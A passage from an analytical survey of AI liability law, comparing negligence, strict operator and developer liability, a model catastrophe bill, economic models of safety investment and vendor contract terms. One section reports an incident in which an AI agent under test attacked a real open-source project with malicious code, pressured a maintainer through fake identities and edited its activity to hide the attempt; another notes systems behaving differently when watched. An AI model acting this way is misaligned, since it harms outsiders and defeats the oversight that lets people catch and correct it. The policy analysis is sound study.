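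The model also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether competition would increase investment. It assumes that both parties can pay for all the harm they cause and that they cannot sign a contract that moves money between them after an accident. De Chiara and colleagues note that if either party could not pay in full, the best division of liability would change and regulation might be needed.

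The model's main limitation for alignment is that it covers only errors. A hallucination is equally likely whether or not anyone is watching, and the architect finds the same share of them each time. A system that pursued a goal its users had not given it might behave differently under supervision or hide what it had done. How often checks succeeded would then depend on the system itself, and they might fail most often in the most dangerous cases. That would weaken the case for relying on operators, but the model does not show by how much. It also treats safety as making one system more accurate, and does not address whether a developer should release a dangerous system at all.

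### Dynamite and tigers

In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil centers his argument on the decision to release a model. He compares developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous and imposes strict liability for them, because they are uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when done carefully.

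Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had carried out the usual safety training and testing, but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. A developer that had done this work would probably owe nothing if someone got around the safeguards and used the model to run an enormous scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

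Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $500 million but cause $800 million of expected harm to outsiders, and no known technique would reduce that harm. A developer liable only for negligence could take every standard precaution, release the model and keep the $500 million. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $300 million, so it would wait for better techniques. Holding back a model in this way is part of investing in alignment, and negligence law does little to encourage it. Strict liability also leaves the release decision to the developer, who knows the most about the model. Weil thinks regulators are poorly placed to write detailed safety rules while alignment remains an unsolved technical problem.

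Weil responds to the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that developers and their customers would still go ahead wherever the benefits exceeded the risks. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan disputes this, partly because outsiders share in the benefits of AI as well as its harms.

Weil's case is weaker for basic alignment research. He concedes that developers would probably spend too little on it even if they expected to pay for the harm their systems caused, because competitors benefit from the results too. Suppose an interpretability method cost $100 million to develop and saved each of five developers $30 million in damages. Together they would gain $50 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $70 million. Strict liability might therefore lead a developer to test its own model thoroughly but invest little in this kind of research. Weil suggests prizes and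 subsidies to support such research. He would also add punitive damages to deal with harms too large for any company to pay for.

American courts have been reluctant to extend the abnormally dangerous category, so they would have to change direction to adopt his proposal. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, points out that the category has also traditionally concerned physical injury and property damage. It would not help someone who was refused a loan, and it might not help the victims of a data breach. Porcaro thinks that courts could stretch the category to cover such harms, and that state legislatures could act without waiting for them.

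### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a law for American states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so no court would have to decide whether these activities are. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

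The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, a threshold each state could change. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months and across all of a developer's models, so a company whose models caused two deaths a week through bad medical advice would pass the threshold within a year. This brings the bill closer to ordinary accidents than its title suggests. Liability also jumps at the threshold. If damages were $10 million per death, a developer whose models had caused 99 deaths would owe nothing under the bill, while one more death would apparently make it liable for $1 billion. Other laws would still apply below the threshold,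 but victims would generally have to prove negligence or a defect.

Where several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable and could recover from one another according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill would exempt operators, cloud providers, end users and smaller companies that build on a frontier model, though they could still be liable under other laws. This exemption is awkward when a small company deliberately removes a frontier model's safeguards. The company would not be strictly liable for the result because it had never carried out a large enough training run, but the original developer might be.

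That risk is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's numerical parameters) so that anyone can run or modify the model. A developer cannot recall published weights or cut off a dangerous user. The bill would make the developer strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years of publication. Developers would have a strong reason to test for misuse before publishing, and probably also to publish less.

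In a companion bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm because, in practice, only they have access to a model's design choices, training data, test results and controls. In both bills, it complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto customers who have little ability to test a model or make it safer. The catastrophe bill would therefore void any term requiring someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. Developers could still pass part of the cost on to customers by raising prices, but no customer could end up responsible for a billion-dollar judgment.

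*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, predicts a powerful incentive to make models safe before release but offers no evidence on the size of this effect. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold money in reserve, so a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would have a weaker incentive than the summary implies.

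### A model that attacked a real project

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide which party should have prevented an accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the task 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

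In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Suppose instead that the maintainer had accepted the code and that companies using the software had lost $10 million. AISI would be the operator, although it is a public body, not a business. It could have prevented the attack cheaply. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, both standard practice in its cyber testing at the time. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, it had also misconfigured the instructions, so the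 task appeared impossible within the intended limits. AISI has since begun tightening its network controls and introducing live monitoring. A rule that made the operator pay the $10 million would have given it a reason to do so earlier.

The case against the developer rests on how the model acted where its instructions left it free to choose. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, the agent went outside the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where,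 if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Only Anthropic could have trained Mythos 5 differently. An operator can contain a model's bad behaviour in its own systems, but the developer can correct it for every customer at once. AISI (2026) accepts that alignment failures contributed to the incident but insists that a test environment must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

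For this particular attack, blocking internet access was almost certainly the cheaper and more reliable precaution. The implications for ordinary businesses are less clear. If specialists in dangerous models overlooked the risk, a lender or a hospital might well do the same, which favours making the developer pay. But most customers would not have switched off the filters, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. An operator's checks may also work less well against an agent that edits the record of its actions than against the random errors in the economists' model. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications for its actions could make monitoring harder.

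Developer liability could discourage outside testing. Anthropic had supplied its model for testing without the usual filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which the company's models reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured its test environment. A developer that had to pay for every such mistake might stop giving outsiders unfiltered access, and the tests that reveal this behaviour would become rarer. A legislature could avoid this by making the tester responsible for containment, or by letting the developer recover what it paid from a careless tester.

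Under Porcaro's version of strict liability, the company hosting a model and the user running it could be jointly and severally liable. Porcaro's example is a series of breaches caused by a model that OpenAI was testing with few safeguards. The company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of them. Because OpenAI was both developer and operator, it would have had to pay whether the rule made developers or operators liable.

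## The case for fault-based liability and for limiting liability

Strict liability, whether on the operator or the developer, makes a company pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Defenders of negligence think this discourages useful products along with dangerous ones, and that courts can adapt fault-based rules to AI. Other writers want to reduce the role of lawsuits of every kind and rely mostly on markets, regulators and contracts.

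### Useful answers that earn the developer little

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the most detailed defence of negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan notes that a general-purpose model benefits many people who pay its developer little or nothing, so under strict liability the developer would pay for all the harm its model caused while collecting only part of the benefit.

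One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have good reasons, but a few will use the answers to harm themselves. Suppose the answers earn the developer $1 million a year, are worth $20 million to users beyond what they pay, and lead to $5 million of harm. Society gains a net $16 million. A strictly liable developer would lose $4 million, so it would train the model to refuse. A developer liable only for negligence would go on answering, provided it trusted courts to see that the benefits outweighed the harm.

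Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect the developer's choice between having the model answer and having it refuse. The developer would receive a subsidy of $20 million a year whether or not the model answered, and refusing would still save $4 million. Only a payment tied to these answers would help, and the government would have to work out similar payments for a vast range of uses it cannot predict.

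This argument assumes that the developer cannot charge for the benefit. If it could collect another $5 million from the people asking about doses, it could pay the damages and still make a profit. That is difficult with a flat monthly subscription and impossible with a free chatbot. It is easier for a business such as a lender, which can pay damages out of its profits from a scoring model. The argument is therefore weaker against strict operator liability in lending than against strict liability for the maker of a general chatbot. Operator liability also gives the developer a reason to block useful answers, or to make the model safer, only to the extent that its customers' costs reduce its own profits.

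Insurance is another difficulty. Courts have refused to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product, partly because the component maker could not insure against every possible use. Ramakrishnan thinks this reasoning applies even more strongly to general-purpose models. If a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, he would let the patient claim from the university, but not from the original developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

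A legislature could confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the boundary clearly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code would, since that helps defenders as well as attackers. He thinks the only sensible way to sort such cases is to weigh risks against benefits, as negligence law already does. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids the problem by setting its limits by computing power and number of deaths, though those limits are arbitrary.

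### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A victim who sues for negligence has to find out what the developer did wrong, which costs money and may deter her from suing. Ramakrishnan would let the model's behaviour serve as evidence of negligence. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, or assures a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him, the developer probably either missed a serious flaw through poor testing or knew of it and released the model anyway.

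Under the milder version of Ramakrishnan's proposal, a jury could infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. Under the stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already draw similar inferences from accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur. They would still need to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's own specific intentions.

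Many errors would fall outside any of these definitions. A medical chatbot malfunctions when it invents plainly false information, but not when it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The refused borrower's low score looks more like the wrong diagnosis. Her loss is also purely financial, and American negligence law seldom covers such losses. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to them when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, for instance when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Misreading gaps in an employment record probably would not meet that test.

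His proposal would give developers a strong reason to prevent flagrant failures and keep proof of their precautions, but a weaker reason to reduce ordinary errors. One clear advantage over strict operator liability is that the victim can claim directly from the developer, so the developer's liability does not depend on whether the operator can pass the cost on.

### Ramakrishnan and Weil on release and proof

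Weil's main objection to negligence is that it does not cover the decision to release a model. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

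Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and that courts have taken this view of other activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. Courts do not ask drivers to justify each trip, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of dangerous AI systems.

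He also looked for lawsuits over dangerously misaligned behaviour in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. He found none. The developers had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan seems to be right on legal principle, but it is less clear that juries would often find a release negligent. A drug that nobody should take is an easy case, but a frontier model may be useful to millions of people. In the earlier example, a model would earn its developer $500 million and cause $800 million of expected harm. To find its release negligent, a jury would need estimates of the harm that was foreseeable beforehand and of the benefit to users, and most of the evidence for both would come from the developer. Under strict liability the developer would still have to make these estimates, but nobody would have to prove them in court. The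 lawsuits so far provide little evidence for either side, because few have progressed far and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of the earliest.

Weil also doubts that victims can prove that carelessness caused their injuries. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The victim must show both that skipping the tests was careless and that running them would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found and fixed the flaw. The second may be very hard to show when nobody can trace how the model produced the advice.

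Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a missing crewman last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, yet the court ordered full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

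But courts are lenient about causation mainly when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If a victim used the malfunction to show carelessness, and then used that inferred carelessness to show causation, she would have proved little more than that the model malfunctioned and she got hurt. A court that accepted this would be close to imposing strict liability for malfunctions. Ramakrishnan concedes that his doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice. His remaining disagreement with Weil is largely about misuse, plausible errors and catastrophes.

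He also worries that strict liability gives a developer poor incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it anyway, and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks. He therefore does not expect negligence law to be enough, and wants a regulator or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

### Different rules for different harms

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey doubt that any single rule will suit AI. They would use negligence for some applications and harms, product liability or strict liability for others, and special legislation where none of these works. They think the opacity of AI models is less of an obstacle than many scholars suppose, because courts can often judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing what happened inside the model. They worry more about whether courts can keep several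 rules distinct. Over centuries, judges have moved from many specialised rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and they would have to reverse that trend for what looks like one technology.

General-purpose models make this harder, since the same model may write advertisements for a florist and summarise records for a hospital. The developer may not know which rule will apply until a customer has chosen the use. Rules that vary by use are therefore easier to apply to operators, who know what they are using the model for. The European Parliament took roughly this approach with its list of high-risk systems.

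Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all AI harms. An AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, so he sees no reason to treat them alike. He expects negligence and product liability to handle most cases, as they have with earlier technologies. He would use specific legislation for potential catastrophes and insurance for most losses that tort law does not cover. He also argues that no theory of tort law justifies one system for harm done by AI and another for the same harm done by people.

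Applying strict liability to AI but fault-based liability to people could discourage firms from adopting AI that makes fewer errors. Suppose a lender's clerks wrongly refuse 500 of every 10,000 applicants, while a model would wrongly refuse 300, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant 3,000 euros. If the lender is strictly liable for the model's errors but owes nothing for careful clerks' mistakes, it would owe 900,000 euros in damages after switching to the model. Unless the model saved more than that in other ways, the lender would keep its clerks, and 200 more applicants would be wrongly refused, losing a total of 600,000 euros. A legislature could avoid this by making the lender strictly liable for both kinds of error, but few advocates of AI liability propose that.

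### How mock jurors divide the blame

Fault-based rules usually require someone, in America often a jury, to decide how much each party is to blame. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that companies may benefit when jurors first blame the AI system. Each of the 199 mock jurors judged two of four invented cases: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. They divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI system, the person using it and the system itself, then divided it again, leaving out the system.

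Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript first gave identical verdicts: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Their second verdicts were quite different. The payments below assume that the loss is $100,000 and that each defendant pays only their own share.

| What the participant did with the AI system's 15 per cent | Victim's fault | Deployer's fault | User's fault | Deployer pays | Victim recovers in total |
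|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Gave it to the victim and user, and lowered the deployer's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In 97 verdicts, participants at first put some of the blame on the AI system. In 71 of these, or 73 per cent, the deployer did not take on all of the system's share. Some of it went to the victim alone in 23 verdicts, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. This measure rests on the view that the deployer ought to absorb the whole share, which Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to. They wrote two of the accidents so that the deployer contributed nothing to the harm. A more cautious measure counts only blame beyond a proportional increase in everyone's share. By that measure, blame shifted to the victim or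 user in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 per cent.

The participants then divided the fault again after learning how the law would turn their percentages into money. Some learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50 per cent at fault. Few seem to have adjusted their findings to get the result they wanted. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not heard of such a rule. One juror did lower the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to keep the victim eligible for compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

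Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would help a victim when the blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 verdicts where the blame shifted only to the victim. The researchers believe joint and several liability would also lead companies to spend more on alignment, but they did not test this.

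Strict operator liability is less exposed to the problem because the operator's payment does not depend on its share of the blame. The problem could still arise under the European Parliament's draft, which would have reduced the award of a victim who contributed to the harm. It is uncertain how much this matters in real trials, because the participants worked alone from short descriptions, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors.

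### When markets and regulators already reward safety

Fault-based liability still relies on lawsuits. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell question whether lawsuits against manufacturers are worth their cost. They weigh three possible benefits: safer products, prices that signal risk to customers, and compensation. Each counts only to the extent that it wouldn't occur without lawsuits. Even without them, a company that sells dangerous products may lose customers, regulators set safety standards for many goods, and insurance covers many injuries.

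The legal costs of product liability are large. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that Americans filed about 79,000 product liability cases in 2006. For each dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. If victims of some product received $100 million, liability would therefore have to prevent more than $100 million of harm to be worthwhile, leaving aside the value of compensation to people without insurance. The studies available at the time covered several widely sold products and found no measurable increase in safety from product liability for any of them. A modest improvement would be hard to detect in products that were becoming safer for other reasons, but these findings are a reason not to assume that liability makes products safer.

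AI only partly fits the conditions under which Polinsky and Shavell think liability does little good. The best-known models are widely sold and their failures make news, which helps market pressure work. But buyers often cannot judge how safe a model is, and the United States regulates frontier models much less strictly than medicines or cars.

Polinsky and Shavell also see a stronger case for making a company liable to strangers, such as fishermen whose waters it pollutes, than to customers, because strangers cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Many victims of AI systems are in that position. The software maintainer whom an AI agent attacked had bought nothing from the agent's developer. The refused borrower chose the lender but not its scoring model, and a lender loses little when an applicant it has rejected goes elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning therefore supports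 limiting a chatbot company's liability to its subscribers much more than it supports limiting an operator's liability to people who are not its customers.

### Software and the return of contract

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball makes a case for limiting liability. He credits the growth of American software partly to the difficulty of suing its makers. Software rarely causes physical injury directly, courts have no settled standard of care for programmers, and users must accept contracts that disclaim liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* recounts that contracts once dominated liability more generally, until courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical products. Ball points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers also had legal protection. But vaccines and rocket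 launches need government approval, so these examples support replacing liability with regulation better than they support having neither.

Ball does not expect software's protection to last for AI, and thinks that developers would do better to negotiate a replacement than to rely on the present situation. One option is a regulator whose approval would protect developers from most or all liability. Another is a set of industry best practices that would give the same protection to any company following them, while leaving others free to take their chances in court. He warns that the protection for best practices might not last, because limits on liability have gradually eroded in the past. (He also believes that Europe's new liability rules for software exclude AI, which is wrong: the revised Product Liability Directive covers it.)

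Ball's more ambitious idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each business customer. A developer might offer a florist generous cover for losses and a hospital much less. The contracts could also provide for injured bystanders, and in return developers would be immune from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models. Ball excludes catastrophes from the scheme. He believes liability alone does little to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks.

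A reader, in a reply published below the essay, points out the main weakness of this scheme. Contracts can divide losses between a developer and its customer, but it is harder to settle what a careless developer owes an injured person who has no contract with either. Ball answers that the contract could include her. But neither company has much reason to be generous to a stranger who isn't part of the negotiation, so her protection would depend almost entirely on the minimum terms that legislators imposed.

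Strict operator liability could give operators the missing reason to bargain with developers. A hospital that had to pay every patient harmed by its AI system would want the developer to share the cost. Another reader observed that business users already bear more of the liability than software makers do, since the seller of a recruitment program can say that the customer chose whom to hire. That reader drew the opposite conclusion, that any protection from liability should cover users too. Victims might then have nobody to claim from.

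### Safety standards in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Illinois considered a bargain of the kind Ball describes. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms", such as a significant loss of life, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer could qualify by meeting requirements on safety protocols and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50's summary, it could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

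The difference between negligence and recklessness can decide whether a developer is liable. Suppose a $50 million test would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster. The test would avoid $100 million in expected harm, so a court could well find that skipping it was negligent. Under SB 3444, a developer that had met the published requirements would owe nothing for the disaster unless skipping the test was reckless. The bill's effect on alignment investment would therefore depend almost entirely on how demanding those requirements were. A duty to publish a safety plan, for example, gives a developer little reason to do more than that.

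Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and in April it was still in the committee that had received it on 18 February. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Illinois did enact SB 315 in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers in the state must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's law lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, before it passed in 2025.

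Bargaining in Congress has mostly been about whether federal rules should replace state ones. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended it, arguing that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that the proposal would remove the means of holding developers accountable without replacing them.

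Later drafts offered more in return. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barring states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws. Neither draft has become law. Their effect on victims would depend on whether they displaced only state AI statutes or also ordinary negligence claims, which arise under state law too. In October, by contrast, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch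 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

If operators remain liable, victims can still collect compensation when the law protects developers. But a law like SB 3444 might also stop an operator from suing the developer to recover what it paid. The operator could then pass the cost on only through prices and contracts.

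## Whether the cost reaches the developer through prices and contracts

A lender that has paid 6 million euros to borrowers who were wrongly refused loans has four ways to pass some of that loss to the developer. It can pay less for the model, obtain an indemnity, sue the developer, or switch to a rival developer. Operator liability gives the developer a reason to invest in safety only if at least one of these works.

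### How much of the saving a developer can charge for

In the earlier example of fifty operators, the developer collected 80 per cent of what its safety programme saved its customers. Whether a real developer could collect that much depends on bargaining. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one developer that supplies several competing firms. The firms, not the developer, bear the cost of accidents, much as under strict operator liability.

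The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. The firms know how safe the model is when they negotiate, so hidden quality does not affect the result.

The developer may still invest too little, because it spends the money before negotiating with its customers, and bargaining then divides the gain from a safer model between them. If the developer gets only half of the fifty operators' combined $25 million saving, it receives $12.5 million and loses money on its $15 million programme. The operators would be better off if together they paid enough to cover the programme, but each negotiates alone.

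Tsoy measures safety training by the number of training examples. If the developer uses n examples and a firm adds k, the effective amount is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general training carries over to the firm's task. Each firm has a target amount beyond which more training costs more than it saves, and makes up whatever the developer has left undone. While the firms are still adding training, and if they pay a flat subscription, the developer chooses

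n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

Here m is the number of firms, φ is the developer's share of the gain, λ is the cost of one example to a firm, and λₚ is its cost to the developer. The same formula without φ gives the best amount for the industry as a whole.

Suppose there are ten firms, every example costs 1, and φ and ρ are both one half. The developer chooses 6.25 examples, but the industry would do best with 25. If each firm's target is 8, the developer's training contributes 2.5 and each firm adds 5.5. With 25 examples, the developer would contribute 5 and each firm would add 3. The final products are equally safe either way, but training costs about 60 in total instead of 54. These totals exclude the first example, which is free because it stands for the model's baseline safety.

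So the developer's underinvestment need not cause more accidents if customers can make up for it. A lender may be able to retrain a scoring model, but it could not have trained Claude Mythos 5 to stop attacking real people. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that more data can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

The formula also leaves out the cost of accidents, which is awkward for operator liability. If damages go up, the firms raise their targets and do more training, but the developer does exactly as much as before. As long as the firms are adding their own training, an extra example from the developer saves them training costs rather than accident costs.

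Higher damages affect the developer only when it does enough training that the firms add none of their own. This is more likely when the developer has many customers, since they all benefit from the same training. If the firms add no training, ρ is one half, and accident costs fall in proportion to effective training, doubling the avoidable accident costs raises the developer's investment by 59 per cent. The case where firms add no training may be the more realistic one for large AI developers, because they have thousands of business customers.

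A developer's incentive to invest also depends on how it charges. Many developers charge business customers by the token, a small unit of text, which raises the customer's cost for each additional sale it makes. Tsoy finds that this leaves the developer with less profit and less reason to invest than a flat subscription would. In the example with ten firms, if their products are moderately close substitutes, the developer's choice falls from 6.25 to about 4.1.

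In Tsoy's model, a firm's option to switch to a rival has little effect on the developer's incentive to invest in safety. A firm with a good alternative can insist on a lower fee, but the discount is the same whether or not the developer has made its AI slightly safer, so an extra safety measure earns the developer as much as it would if the firm had no alternative. However, Tsoy matches firms with developers before any safety training takes place, so no developer can win customers by being safer. Real developers can do this if customers are able to tell which AI is safer.

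### What changes when the developer is liable

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable as well. If this liability comes on top of what the firms already owe, it directly encourages investment because accidents cost more. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest in improving it.

The balance depends on how much of the harm training can prevent. Investment rises and falls with the product

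(1 − a − aₚ − w)(b + bₚ),

where 1 is the most any consumer would pay, w is the cost of running the model, and a is the firm's other costs, including accidents that no amount of training prevents. The accident costs that training can reduce are b for the firm and bₚ for the developer. The developer's liability for unpreventable accidents is aₚ.

Suppose a and w add up to 0.4 and b is 0.02. Without developer liability, the product is 0.012. If the law adds 0.01 of preventable costs and 0.05 of unpreventable ones, the product rises to 0.0165 and investment goes up. If the unpreventable costs are 0.25 instead, the product falls to 0.0105 and investment goes down. Making a developer pay for harm that nobody knows how to prevent can therefore reduce its spending on preventing the harm that it can.

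The result is different if the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the developer. Suppose a firm pays $300 in fees and expects to pay $100 in damages. If the law makes the developer responsible for $40 of those damages, the fee rises to $340. The firm still expects to pay $400 in total, and the developer still expects to keep $300 after damages, so neither changes its investment in safety.

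It would hardly matter whether the operator or the developer paid if fees adjusted freely, customers could see how safe the model is, and the two companies could also agree on how much safety training the customer will do. De Chiara and colleagues found that who pays matters a great deal when buyers cannot see accuracy. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AI companies' contracts and customers are like.

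### What developers promise their customers

Standard contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The contract excludes indirect and consequential losses and caps each side's remaining liability at the fees of the previous twelve months. The cap applies even to claims for negligence or strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

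Suppose the lender had paid 120,000 euros in fees over the past year. It could then recover at most 2 per cent of its 6 million euros from the developer. It might get nothing, because an arbitrator could treat payments to borrowers as an indirect loss or find that the developer had broken no promise. Arbitration also might not produce a public ruling that other customers could use.

The limit does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic covers customers against claims that their authorised, paid use of its services, or the resulting outputs, violated someone's intellectual property. Customers must cover Anthropic against claims related to their own data or to prohibited uses of the model. The table applies these terms to a claim of 6 million euros, assuming that none of the exceptions applies.

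| Who sues, and why | Developer pays | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| An author sues the lender because an output copied her work | 6 million euros | Nothing |
| Borrowers sue the lender over wrongful refusals | At most 120,000 euros | At least 5.88 million euros |
| A victim sues the developer because the lender used the model for a prohibited purpose | Nothing | 6 million euros |

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, divide the risks similarly. The company covers intellectual property claims over outputs, but customers who use its financial tools remain responsible for their decisions. Customers are also responsible for supervising OpenAI's AI agents and for what those agents do on their behalf. Test versions of new features carry no indemnity, although their failures are probably the hardest for customers to predict. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement also limited the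 company's general liability to twelve months' fees.

These are standard terms, and a large bank may be able to negotiate better ones, since Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign. Negotiated terms are usually confidential, so the published terms are better evidence of what a small lender gets than of what the largest customers get.

The pattern appears to be common. The contract-analysis company TermScout found that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33 per cent offered an intellectual property indemnity, according to figures that Stanford's CodeX centre published in March 2025. Only 17 per cent of the contracts promised that the product would work as documented. The figures cover AI vendors in general, many of which build on other companies' models.

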